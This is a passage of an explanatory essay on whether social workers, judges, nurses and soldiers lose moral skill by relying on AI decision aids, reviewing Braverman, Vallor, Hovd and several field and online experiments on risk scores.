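# Moral deskilling of people who work with AI decision aids

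## What is moral deskilling, and how would one recognise it?

Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill, or the failure to acquire it, because of the way an employer organises or automates work. Philosophers took the idea from the sociology of factory labour and now apply it to soldiers, doctors and others who increasingly use software to make decisions about people's lives. Philosophers worry that people who rely on such software become worse at moral judgement, or come to judge by whatever the software measures. Whether this happens is still largely unknown, partly because it is hard to say what evidence would show it.

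Every weekday morning at a child-protection office in Colorado, teams of about five social workers go through the latest reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide, family by family, whether to send an investigator. They send one in roughly 30 percent of cases. During a trial that Grimon and Mills (2025) describe in *Better Together?*, the teams could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, from below half a percent for a score of 1 to 48 percent for a score of 20.

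The team must also consider the allegation that prompted the call, which the model does not use. The model draws mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. State law requires the team to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. Nobody should investigate an allegation that does not legally amount to abuse or neglect, however long the child's history or high the score. Workers also considered fairness between groups, and they seem to have asked whether a visit would help, which is a separate question from how much danger the child is in.

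A decision aid is software that scores, ranks or recommends options while a person formally makes the decision. That person is the operator, who might be a social worker, judge, triage nurse or targeting officer. The objective is the quantity that designers built the system to predict or optimise, which in this example is removal from home. Moral skill is the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it and act on it.

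The Colorado trial randomly assigned households to have a score available or not, and Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children from those households over 17 months. Injury-related hospitalisations were 21 percent lower where teams could see the score, the overall rate of investigation did not change, and workers did not mechanically follow the scores. The trial is good evidence of how the aid affects decisions. It found no sign of damaged judgement, but it provides very little evidence of how the aid affects the workers themselves, because the same pool of workers handled both groups of families. If months of seeing scores had changed how they thought, for better or worse, the change would have affected both groups and largely cancelled out in the comparison.

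### From the machine shop to moral judgement

The word "deskilling" comes from an argument about factories. The encyclopedia entry *de-skilling* simply summarises the thesis of Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and steelworker who became a publisher. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) described what happened to the machinist. In the late nineteenth century, a machinist worked from a drawing and decided for himself which tool to use, how deep and how fast to cut, and when to regrind the tool. Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", counted twelve such variables and spent twenty-six years testing them on more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. From then on, his machinists had to follow instructions based on his experiments.

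Braverman drew three principles from this. Management gathers the workers' knowledge and turns it into rules, so that production no longer depends on craft. It moves planning into an office and leaves the workers to carry out the plans, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. It then uses its monopoly on knowledge to control each step of the work.

He also noticed that the loss becomes hard to see. Many of the new factory hands came from farms, had never practised the craft and accepted the job as it was. He thought that over several generations the word "skill" comes to mean less, so people end up judging the loss by a lower standard.

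Critics replied that Braverman overstated deskilling and understated the new skills that machines require, as John Bellamy Foster recounts in his introduction to a later edition of Braverman's book. Others accused him of nostalgia for artisan work, an objection he had already countered in his own introduction, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025).

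The philosopher Shannon Vallor brought the concept of moral deskilling into military ethics in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013). Noemi Manders-Huits had already written about it in a 2006 paper that Vallor cites, but Vallor added the argument that moral skill comes from practice and that automation may take the practice away. She regards it as an empirical question whether any given technology has this effect. She also allows that legalistic templates and decision trees could have the same effect without a computer. Similarly, Hovd's *Tools of war and virtue* treats institutional structures as a source of ethical deskilling.

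The analogy with the factory is inexact in one respect, because Taylor's machinist lost the power to decide, whereas the operator of a decision aid keeps it, at least on paper. A social worker who sees a score of 17 may still send nobody. The claim of moral deskilling therefore needs evidence that seeing a recommendation erodes a skill the operator is still free to use. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) names moral deskilling as a key concern for designers and warns that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical conditions for dissent. That would be serious, but it is a loss of opportunity rather than skill, and an operator might recover from it as soon as the conditions change.

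Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is related to deskilling and easy to confuse with it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into omission errors, where the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where the operator acts on a wrong recommendation despite information to the contrary. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The EU's AI Act also uses the term, in *Article 14* (European Commission), which requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables human overseers to stay aware of the tendency. Automation bias concerns how someone treats a piece of advice at the time, so a person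 can show it when first using a tool, without having lost any moral skill.

### Four claims under one name

Writers on moral deskilling often run different claims together. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion article on medical training, define it as a decline in "ethical sensitivity and moral judgment resulting from over-reliance on technology". A few lines later they are writing about automation that distances clinicians from the moral side of care. But a clinician can be distant and still perfectly perceptive. At least four things could be going on:

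- A skill once held decays. A judge who has set bail with a risk score for ten years no longer thinks to ask, when the score is missing, who will look after the defendant's children.
- A skill is never acquired. A nurse who learned triage from ranked lists has never had to decide alone which of two patients can wait.
- The skill remains, but the operator's priorities move toward the objective. A social worker still sees that a visit would frighten a family and achieve little, but she lets the risk of removal outweigh that more often than she used to.
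- The skill remains, but the operator no longer feels called on to use it. A targeting officer could work out whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, but assumes that somebody settled the question before the target reached the screen.

El Tarhouny and Farghaly call the nurse's case "never-skilling" and find it more worrying than the decay of existing skills. Braverman's farm recruits are the factory equivalent. The targeting officer's case fits Vallor's point that a person can have moral skills and yet not act on them reliably. The experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) created a similar situation. Software greyed out some of the participants' options as unsafe, leaving only one option in one condition, and participants then judged their own moral responsibility.

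The social worker's case differs from the others because a shift toward objective considerations need not be a loss. In Colorado, teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even at similar levels of underlying risk. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Black children made up under 4 percent of the sample, so the finding calls for some caution. If those workers had come to give more weight to predicted risk and less to their first impression of a family, few people would call that deskilling. Whether such a shift is deskilling depends on which considerations lose weight.

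### What would count as evidence

Moral deskilling is a decline in a person's skill over time, so a researcher needs to test the same people before the aid arrives and repeatedly over the following months. The later tests have to take place with the aid switched off. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that a system may improve what person and machine achieve together while weakening what the person can do alone. A test with the aid running would pick up only the improvement. The researcher also needs a comparison group that does the same work without the aid over the same months, because a heavier caseload or a scandal in the newspapers can change people's judgement too.

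A single test right after the aid is removed would not be enough to show moral deskilling. The Colorado score summarised records that workers could nearly always have looked up themselves. Workers who are out of the habit of searching those records might do badly for a week, for reasons that have little to do with ethics. If they still do badly months later, that explanation is much less plausible.

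If workers never acquired a skill, there is no earlier level to compare them with. A study then has to compare trainees who learn with the aid to trainees who learn without it, and trainees should be assigned to the two groups at random. Both groups would handle the same cases without the aid at the end of training and again some months into the job. The Colorado study randomly assigned households, but a study of deskilling would have to randomly assign workers or whole offices.

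A shift toward the objective is harder to identify, because a change in factual belief can look just like a change in values. Suppose a social worker judges the case for a visit as *aR + bB − cI*, where *R* is her estimate of the danger to the child, *B* is the good a visit would do, *I* is the intrusion on the family, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights she gives them. A high score may raise *R*, which is a change of belief, and a reasonable one if the score is informative. A shift toward the objective is a rise in *a* relative to *b* and *c*. Either change leads to more visits to high-scoring families, so a study cannot distinguish them by counting visits. It has to hold the stated facts fixed and check whether choices still differ. It must then repeat the test without the aid, because a score may influence people only while they can see it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation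 in Human-AI Systems* cites experiments in which people kept reproducing an AI's biases in later, unaided judgements. That makes a lasting shift plausible, though such a bias could as easily be a mistaken belief as a changed value.

An operator may still have the skill of moral judgement but no longer feel called on to use it. Such operators judge the moral side of a case as well as colleagues who have never used the aid when asked to do so, but do not raise it in their ordinary work. Doing poorly in both situations would suggest that the skill itself is missing. Their ordinary work also needs to be compared with that of colleagues who have never used the aid, since many people keep quiet about moral questions at work whether or not they use one.

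Studies with these features are scarce. For *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) searched specifically for documented harms to thinking in general, rather than to moral judgement. They found 584 empirical papers, only 21 of which dealt with recent AI tools. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-report, and most studies in the whole collection measured people only once. Self-report seems an especially poor way to measure moral skill. In a small-scale version of Braverman's sinking standard, someone who has stopped noticing that a patient is frightened will probably not notice that she has stopped.

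### Why agreement with the aid proves so little

How often operators go along with the machine is not enough on its own to show moral deskilling. Spanish police have used a program called VioGén to score how likely a victim of domestic violence is to suffer more of it. Officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but officials said that officers accept it about 95 percent of the time, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the program had assessed, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, so the 95 percent figure describes the earlier system.

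Some of the officers may have stopped thinking, but the 95 percent figure can't establish this because it has no baseline. If officers working alone would have reached the same rating in 93 cases out of 100 (an invented number), the program changed very little. The killings show that low scores were sometimes terribly wrong, but not whether an officer could have known it at the time, or whether one who had never used the program would have done better. The same 95 percent could come from veterans whose judgement has deteriorated, recruits who never developed any, officers who now care only about repeat violence, officers who leave the decision to the program, or conscientious officers with a fairly accurate tool.

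Agreement with a tool is not a reliable sign of trust in it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that when a tool's objective leaves out some of what matters, an operator can believe a score completely and still override it because something else counts for more in that case. Their evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a screening tool since 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. An overall agreement rate would hide this pattern because it doesn't show which recommendations workers rejected.

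*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, draws on a 2012 proposal by Goddard and colleagues to record a person's own judgement, then show them the machine's advice, and count the correct first judgements that wrong advice overturns. This isolates automation bias far better than measuring agreement with the machine does. If anything, an overturned judgement is evidence against deskilling, since the person had just reached the right answer unaided. The method also requires a right answer, which a pathologist's slide usually has but the question of whether to send an investigator to a frightened family may not. Where there is none, a study of moral skill needs some other standard, such as what experienced people who have never used the aid notice in the same case and how they weigh it.

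## Why might handing judgements to a machine weaken moral skill?

Experienced people who have never used an aid are a sensible standard only if experience taught them to judge well. Vallor believes it did. She works in virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that puts good character at the centre of morality. On this view, virtues such as honesty and courage are stable traits that people acquire by habit. A child starts to become honest by copying an honest adult. After years of practice she tells the truth easily and has learned whom to tell, when, how and how much. Aristotle used the word phronesis, or practical wisdom, for this ability to judge well what a particular situation requires.

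### Vallor's two arguments

Vallor's main argument, which one could call the practice argument, has four steps:

1. Moral virtue requires moral skill. Someone who sincerely wants to do right will still fail if she cannot see what the situation calls for.
2. People acquire moral skill by making moral decisions again and again, learning from the results, and taking correction from others who already have the skill.
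3. Automation takes many of these decisions away from people, or leaves too little time and room to make them properly.
4. People who work with the machine therefore lose moral skill or never acquire it, even if the machine decides well.

Aristotle thought that a virtuous person must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a firm character. Vallor counts moral skill as part of that knowledge, so skill is necessary for virtue but not sufficient. Hovd doubts that Aristotle's list shows a separate set of skills underlying the virtues. He doesn't pursue this objection, because Aristotle thought that people acquire both skills and virtues by habit, and the practice argument depends only on that.

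Vallor wrote mostly about weapons that pick their own targets while a human can veto their choices. An operator with a fraction of a second to object cannot investigate anything, and one who supervises dozens or hundreds of drones may have less discretion than an air traffic controller. She also cannot learn from the machine as an apprentice learns from a master, because it reacts too fast and works too differently from a human mind to serve as a model. Vallor accepts that soldiers have always had to make snap decisions, but thinks that virtue is what lets people see the right course quickly, without working it out from principles. Officers who keep a battle from turning into a massacre draw on a great deal of moral knowledge that they had to acquire.

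The practice argument applies less well to a decision aid than to a weapon with a human veto, because operators such as the Colorado social workers still discuss and decide each case. Vallor's closest example is an algorithm from the US military academy at West Point that ranks the members of a terrorist network by their value as targets, and tends to put mid-level lieutenants above senior commanders. She asks what moral qualities officers would need if human troops still carried out the raid but software had also decided whether to kill or capture the target, when, and with what weapon. How much practice officers get depends largely on how much the software decides. An officer still practises moral judgement when arguing about a ranked list for an hour, but not when simply forwarding the top name.

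Even without a machine, decision makers can lack feedback. A judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. If moral skill depends on learning from results, some operators may have had less skill to lose than the practice argument suggests.

A more basic doubt is whether moral judgement needs this kind of practice at all. The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, calls the argument controversial because people might learn moral judgement purely intellectually, even if behaving well takes practice. The researchers nevertheless expect to show that almost everyone should accept the conclusion. *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (Schuster and Lazar, 2024) notes that philosophers disagree about what moral skill consists of, with some stressing deliberation and others quick, intuitive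 responses. If deliberation matters most, a nurse could probably maintain her judgement by discussing cases in a seminar, but if intuitive responses matter more, she needs to work with patients. Vallor leans towards the second view. She thinks that textbooks alone cannot produce moral skill, and she doubts that simulators have enough at stake to do it.

She has a separate argument about supervisors. Suppose that a program defends a government network and asks a human to approve or reject each counter-attack:

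1. To be fit to override a decision, a person needs expertise in making decisions of the same or a similar kind.
2. People gain that expertise only by making such decisions repeatedly, with feedback.
3. Once the machine makes the decisions, people no longer do.
4. The people who supervise the machine will therefore be unfit to override it.

The practice argument appeals mainly to people who value good character for its own sake. The supervisor argument should also worry people who care only about results, because they are presumably counting on the supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes. The first supervisors of a new system have often spent years making the decisions themselves, so the problem would begin when they retire, and a one-year trial with experienced staff would miss it. Relying on the moral expertise of the engineers who write the software does not help much, because they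 would need somewhere to practise too.

Vallor put the supervisor argument more strongly in 2015. In a passage Hovd quotes, she wrote that a legitimate supervisor must have "more experience and practical wisdom than the supervisee". This seems too demanding. A hospital's chief executive can legitimately overrule a surgeon with far more experience of operating, and no human will ever see as many cases as a large model is trained on. The 2013 version requires only experience of similar decisions, which is much easier to defend.

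### Beyond the battlefield

Most people never decide whom to kill, and they practise moral judgement on more ordinary choices, such as whom to hire, whether to approve a loan or how severely to punish someone. They make many of these choices at work. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman extended the worry to such everyday decisions in 2022, and *From data to meaning* (Alves and Alves, 2025) applies their argument to nursing. As software takes over more of these choices, people have fewer occasions to weigh the details of a case. Eisikovits and Feldman think the resulting weakness may spread from work into private life. They also argue that if exercising judgement is a large part of living well, as Aristotle thought, then a loan officer who does less of it is worse off, however good the loans are.

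Their best-known example is Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man who had lost his job panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun, and Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence. A higher court insisted on the minimum. She imposed it and then resigned. This is a good example of demoralisation but a poor one of deskilling, because the sentencing rules had taken away her discretion but not her skill. A judge who joined the bench ten years later and had never passed a sentence without such rules would be a better test.

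Alves and Alves think nurses learn through repeated rounds of perceiving, weighing, acting and reflecting. Software that gives an answer without reasons, or a default pathway that nurses follow uncritically, could cut these rounds short. Even skilled nurses might then get worse at judging without forgetting any facts. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how nurses learn. Alves and Alves do not measure whether any nurse's judgement has declined.

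An operator has to notice something before she can weigh it, and Schuster and Lazar argue that directing attention well is a moral skill too. They assess attention by its object, its degree, its kind and the reasons for it. Someone who sees a child struggling in shallow water should attend to the child closely enough to respond fast. Ideally, the sight holds her attention without effort, and she looks out of concern rather than fear of a lawsuit. People learn much of this from feedback. A small child stares at a woman in a wheelchair, but most adults have had enough irritated or grateful looks to know how to take account of her needs without treating the wheelchair as the main thing about her.

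Schuster and Lazar write about recommendation software on social media and other online platforms, but their reasoning extends the practice argument to decision aids that leave the choice to a person. A triage nurse given a ranked list of patients can still choose whom to treat first, but the list influences whom she looks at first and, if it shows reasons, which facts about them she looks at. She could therefore lose practice in noticing what matters, even though she still formally makes every decision.

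This could happen even if the list were always right. Schuster and Lazar compare it to driving with an automatic gearbox, which works well most of the time. But when the driver has to haul a heavy load up a mountain, she fails to select the low gear she never uses. They also cite Ophir and colleagues, who found in 2009 that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted. That is only a correlation, and easily distracted people may be more inclined to use media this way. Schuster and Lazar treat the size of the danger as an empirical question.

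Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, uses the term "capacity-hostile environments" for settings where AI gets in the way of people developing their capacities. Her talk *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem* gives examples of what people need in order to develop them: practice, challenge, discernment and flow, which is the state of being absorbed in a task. Automating a repetitive chore may take away nothing that matters, but automating the hard cases and leaving people the easy ones would take away most of the challenge. An employer can check a workplace for these conditions now, without waiting ten years to see whether anyone's judgement has declined. Like Braverman's work, the examples direct attention to how employers organise the work rather than to whether individual workers are lazy. Ferdman includes creative, social and physical capacities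 as well as moral ones. She also includes the capacity to will, which she thinks people need in order to cultivate the rest, though it seems hard to measure.

The same tool may also have opposite effects in different offices. University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises a theoretical paper by Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues on the practical wisdom of managers who use tools such as ChatGPT. Lindebaum's team expects managers to lose this wisdom when they are under intense time pressure and use the tool as a shortcut. Managers who must justify their decisions to others may improve, because they have to work out for themselves whatever the tool does not explain. These predictions come from a model, and researchers could test them fairly directly by giving the same aid to offices with different caseloads and different rules about explaining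 decisions.

Technology has often created new skills too. Vallor noted in 2013 that academics had largely stopped discussing deskilling because computers seemed to be freeing as many workers for demanding tasks as they deskilled. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she warned that current technical, political and economic conditions may prevent automation from opening up new areas in which people can develop expertise and wisdom, as it did in the past. The practice argument is therefore partly a forecast about labour markets, on which a philosopher has no special authority.

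### Does ordinary moral upbringing carry over?

Hovd objects that the practice argument makes sense only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue. He quotes Vallor's 2015 claim that soldiers can acquire military virtues only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. He argues that this would be true only if a soldier's courage had nothing in common with anyone else's. If military courage is just courage in a military setting, a moderately virtuous person already has most of what she needs. She may have to learn new practical skills and the facts of her situation, but she doesn't have to relearn right and wrong.

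Hovd's main example is one that Vallor had also used. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in the My Lai massacre. Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying an observation helicopter there. When he realised what was happening, he landed between the advancing troops and the civilians fleeing them. Vallor sees this as a perfect example of moral skill in war. Hovd agrees, but points to Thompson's life before the army. He had been a boy scout and an active member of the Episcopal church, and his family in Georgia valued discipline and condemned the racism around them. Hovd asks whether it is so hard to imagine a man like that supervising autonomous weapons well.

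Another story that Hovd tells, from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, seems to support him. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six came along the trail with a few goats to spot Scharre's sniper team for the Taliban. Under the laws of war she was a lawful target. When the team discussed the failed mission afterwards, nobody raised the possibility of shooting her, and they presumably hadn't needed to fight in a war to learn that it would be wrong.

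Hovd adds that modern soldiers see too little combat to develop a whole set of virtues from it, so their training must draw on moral skills they already had. He also warns that Vallor's view would make civilian control of the military hard to justify. If only people with experience of war can judge conduct in war, the US Congress is no better placed to oversee the army than an inexperienced supervisor is to oversee a robot.

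Vallor's defenders can answer much of this. The 2013 version of the supervisor argument requires practice in decisions of "the very same or a similar kind", so it does not depend on military virtue being unique. A kind and sensible person may still be bad at triage on her first day. Hovd allows that newcomers need practical skills and a grasp of what is going on, but Vallor counts noticing what matters in a situation as part of moral skill. If automation takes that away, he has conceded much of her case in different terms.

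Thompson's example shows less than Hovd suggests, because the moral question he faced was not difficult. Soldiers were shooting unarmed villagers, and he mainly needed the courage to act. Operators face many less clear questions, such as how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying an ammunition store, and neither the scouts nor the Episcopal church gives much training in answering them. One life story is also not enough to separate the effect of his childhood from that of his military experience.

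Hovd's point about civilian control seems the weakest. Congress has the right to set budgets, laws and general aims because voters elected it, but Vallor's 2013 argument is about competence to overrule a particular decision. Her 2015 wording is more vulnerable to the objection because it makes superior experience a condition of legitimate authority, and her defenders would do better to drop it.

His point that soldiers see little combat is stronger, at least against the claim that only war can teach military virtue. But it has little relevance to the jobs where decision aids are most common. Triage nurses and child-protection workers judge cases every working day, so they get plenty of practice that a decision aid could take away.

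The harm from losing practice at work depends heavily on how easily moral skill transfers between settings, which is an empirical question. If it transfers easily, Hovd is right that a good upbringing prepares people for much of what they will meet at work, but Eisikovits and Feldman may also be right that losing practice at work makes people worse at home. If it transfers poorly, the harm stays at work, where upbringing will do little to repair it. Critics therefore can't use easy transfer to dismiss the problem entirely, though they can point out that ordinary life still offers a great deal of practice.

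### Can an institution lose moral skill?

Hovd wants to keep the idea of deskilling but apply it to institutions. He argues that skills depend on their surroundings, so a person can become less skilful without changing. In 1951, for example, the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 to 12 feet, which made height less of an advantage for tall stars such as George Mikan.

He draws on the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas to explain why this matters in an army. Aquinas thought that commanders and those who obey them need different kinds of practical wisdom, because they are pursuing a common good that none of them could achieve alone. On this view, a soldier's moral judgement depends partly on the institution around her. New technology can change what the institution does so much that her judgement is no longer good enough.

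Hovd's example is the American use of drones against the leaders of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Drone strikes required less money, manpower and political risk than earlier air strikes, so the US could carry out more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that drones raised no new legal problem because the US had attacked enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War, and targeted strikes could be limited and proportionate. Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Hovd thinks that considering only the technology ignores scale. Each strike might be proportionate while the whole campaign leaves civilians living in terror under the constant presence of drones. A single operator may not be able to see this, however good her judgement. Hovd therefore thinks deskilling is more likely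 among military leaders than among average operators.

This danger is real and worth pointing out, but "deskilling" is an odd name for it. The operator can still do everything she could do before, but her institution has started doing something that raises a new moral question, and nobody is responsible for asking it. Testing operators before and after the drones arrived would show no loss of skill. A researcher would have to examine whether anyone in the leadership considers the combined effect of the strikes.

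Hovd also says that moral knowledge can move from professionals' heads into software and institutional rules largely without problems, as long as the institution doesn't lose it. Vallor's defenders should disagree because, as Vallor argued, even sound rules of engagement will not prevent disaster if nobody can apply them with moral expertise. Somebody also has to notice when the rules leave something out, and Hovd's own complaint about drones is that the official reasoning left out scale.

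*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, accepts that the question is important but raises three doubts about how people have asked it: deskilling may be the wrong concept, writers confuse "the warrior" with "the soldier", and their picture of autonomous weapons is highly speculative. The doubt about the concept seems right at least for Hovd's institutional cases. The difference between warriors and soldiers matters if a warrior follows a personal code of honour and a soldier serves a state under orders, because the soldier's ethics would then depend more on the institution. The charge of speculation has some basis in Vallor's work, which asked readers to imagine machines with excellent moral judgement, but it does not apply to worries about decision aids, which are already in everyday use.

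### If outcomes improve, does the lost skill matter?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Vallor cites, hopes for military robots that are free of anger, fear and vengeance and make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. Vallor grants him this for the sake of argument. If such robots do decide better than people, why should anyone, especially the civilians who would otherwise have died, care about the soldiers' moral skill? Decision aids raise a milder version of the same question. Few people would give up the drop in injury-related hospitalisations in the Colorado trial just to keep social workers in practice.

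Vallor agrees that fewer civilian deaths must count in any moral assessment, but denies that only outcomes matter. She compares moral skill with handicraft. She thinks it would be sad if no human could make beautiful and useful objects any more, even if machines could make all that people need, and that losing moral skill would be far worse. This argument is fairly weak. People do regret the decline of handicraft, but they mostly buy factory-made goods, and such mild regret would not justify a single avoidable death.

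Her other reply is stronger. She thinks that ideals of military virtue distinguish soldiers from mercenaries or criminals. These ideals give enemies a reason for some restraint, and they help a society to welcome its soldiers home and to live with its former enemies after the war. If nobody in an army makes moral choices about force any more, the ideals become empty. This reply is also partly about outcomes, though not ones that a casualty count includes. Her evidence is thin, however. She contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the cold reception of Vietnam veterans, but the two wars differed in many other ways.

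Schuster and Lazar give a more everyday reason to think that outcomes aren't all that matters. A babysitter spends the evening staring at her phone while the child happens to put herself to bed and sleep soundly. Nothing goes wrong, but the babysitter is still negligent. In the same way, a patient might reasonably feel that a nurse owed her some attention, even if the software ranked her correctly. However, Schuster and Lazar accept that someone who rescues a drowning child for poor reasons has still done the right thing, and they say that readers who value attention only for its results can share most of their concerns.

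Followers of Kant have another reason for concern, because they think people have a duty to themselves to develop their own capacities. Aylsworth and Castro defend an argument of this kind about the use of large language models in *Using AI, Using Humanity* (2026), replying to the philosopher Martin Sticker's objection that it would absurdly require every student to specialise in the humanities. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), Sticker prefers to start from Kant's rule against treating others merely as means, and he worries that AI may cause some workers to lose their standing as ends in themselves. Sticker's starting point looks more promising for decision aids. A nurse's duty to improve herself doesn't obviously entitle her to practise on patients who would do better if she followed the software. A hospital that reduces her to pressing "accept" may still be wronging her,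 though better pay or more interesting work elsewhere in the hospital might remedy much of that wrong.

People who care only about outcomes still have to decide which outcomes to count. Alves and Alves describe a principle of "epistemic deference", under which people should hand over decisions wherever AI's judgements are better. It is fairly easy to establish that they are better for a single objective, such as the chance of survival. It is much harder when the decision also involves pain, fairness, or a frightened patient's wish to go home. A hospital could record more survivors every year while its patients fared worse in ways nobody recorded. To find this out, someone has to look at the patients and judge what the objective leaves out. The practice and supervisor arguments are both about whether anyone will still be good at that.

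## Do decision aids change how people weigh competing values?

Even an operator who can still judge what a decision aid's objective leaves out may give those considerations less weight once she sees a score. Researchers have tested for this shift toward the objective more directly than for the decay of moral judgement. An online experiment with members of the public seems to show the shift, but the evidence from social workers and judges at work is much less consistent.

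### How a score could crowd out other considerations

Suppose a judge has to decide whether to keep a defendant in jail until his trial. If she releases him, he may miss his court date or commit a crime. If she jails him, he loses his liberty and perhaps his job, and will find it harder to prepare a defence. On her own, she has only a rough sense of these risks and harms. A decision aid estimates a 40 percent risk that he will miss court or commit a crime if released, but gives her no figure for what three months in jail would do to his children. She can easily compare the risk estimate between defendants and cite it if a decision goes wrong. She might therefore rely on it more heavily than on her own hunch about the same risk, without having decided that safety matters more than liberty.

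*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) cites earlier research that makes it plausible that decision aids change how people weigh competing values. In several experiments, people, including financial professionals, became less willing to take risks after being prompted to think about risk. Such an effect works through attention, so it could appear the first time someone uses an aid and disappear when the score is no longer shown.

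The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change in *Value Capture* (2024). Someone has values that are rich and subtle, or that she is still working out. She enters a setting where she is given a simplified version of them, usually a number, and she comes to reason about what to do mainly in terms of that version. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count, or a scholar who wanted to understand something ends up chasing citations. Nguyen thinks numbers are tempting because they are clear and everyone can read them the same way, but both qualities come from leaving out context. He mainly objects that people who adopt these numbers let an institution decide what they care about instead of fitting their values to their own lives.

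Decision aids only partly fit this account. A step count stands in for the walker's own goal, whereas a risk score is a prediction. A judge can believe the prediction completely without thinking that a good decision is one that prevents rearrest. Value capture seems more likely if her court also ranks judges by how many of the people they release are rearrested. Value capture presumably also takes months or years, so a short experiment can test whether a score draws attention to risk but can reveal little about whether anyone's values have changed.

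An aid that recommends whole options, rather than scoring a single factor, could have a similar effect without changing the operator. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, give the example of delivery routes. Someone who plans a route by hand tries to keep it short but rarely finds the shortest one, so the driver usually has some slack. Software that minimises distance removes that slack, so the driver loses the chance to rest or to stop for lunch where he likes. The planner may care about the driver as much as before, but she no longer sees a route that suits him.

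### Separating beliefs from priorities

Comparing decisions made with and without a score is not enough to show that the score changed how people weigh values, since it may have changed only what they believe. Green and Chen mention an earlier study with this problem, in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one.

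Green and Chen divided a decision into two stages, in which a person first estimates the risk and then combines that estimate with everything else that matters to reach a decision. Governments that adopt risk scores generally assume that a score improves the estimate without changing the second stage. Testing this requires knowing how risky people think each case is, but asking them before they decide would itself make them think about risk. Green and Chen therefore had some participants estimate risks and others make decisions about the same cases.

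The researchers recruited Americans in May 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 2,140 who finished and passed comprehension and attention checks. About half dealt with bail, and the rest with government home-improvement loans meant for people on low incomes who cannot get affordable bank loans. A quarter of the participants each estimated the risk for 40 people, and the rest each made decisions about 30 people. Half of the participants also saw a computer's estimate of each person's risk, in steps of 10 percent and without a recommendation. All participants first read an explanation of the main considerations, including those unrelated to risk.

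Green and Chen used the average estimate for each case as its perceived risk, with separate averages for people who saw the score and people who did not. They then fitted this equation to the decisions:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *risk* + *β*₂ × *shown* + *β*₃ × *risk* × *shown*

Here *p* is the probability of a negative decision, meaning jail or a rejected loan. *Risk* is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so 30 percent counts as 3. *Shown* is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 if not. The full model also allows for differences between participants, between cases and between earlier and later decisions. If a score affects only what people believe, *β*₂ and *β*₃ should both be zero. The estimates were:

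| | Bail | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point (*β*₀) | −2.74 | −4.15 |
| Each 10 points of perceived risk (*β*₁) | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Score shown (*β*₂) | −1.14 | +0.74 |
| Each 10 points of perceived risk, added when the score is shown (*β*₃) | +0.27 | +0.05 (not significant) |

For a loan applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent, the right-hand side without the score is −4.15 + 0.60 × 3 = −2.35, which gives an 8.7 percent probability of rejection. With the score, it is −4.15 + 0.74 + (0.60 + 0.05) × 3 = −1.46, which gives 18.8 percent. Participants who saw the score were thus more than twice as likely as those who did not to reject an applicant whom their group considered this risky.

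In the raw figures, the score cut the average perceived risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Yet participants rejected 23.1 percent of applicants with the score and 22.1 percent without it, although one would expect them to approve many more loans when they perceived less risk.

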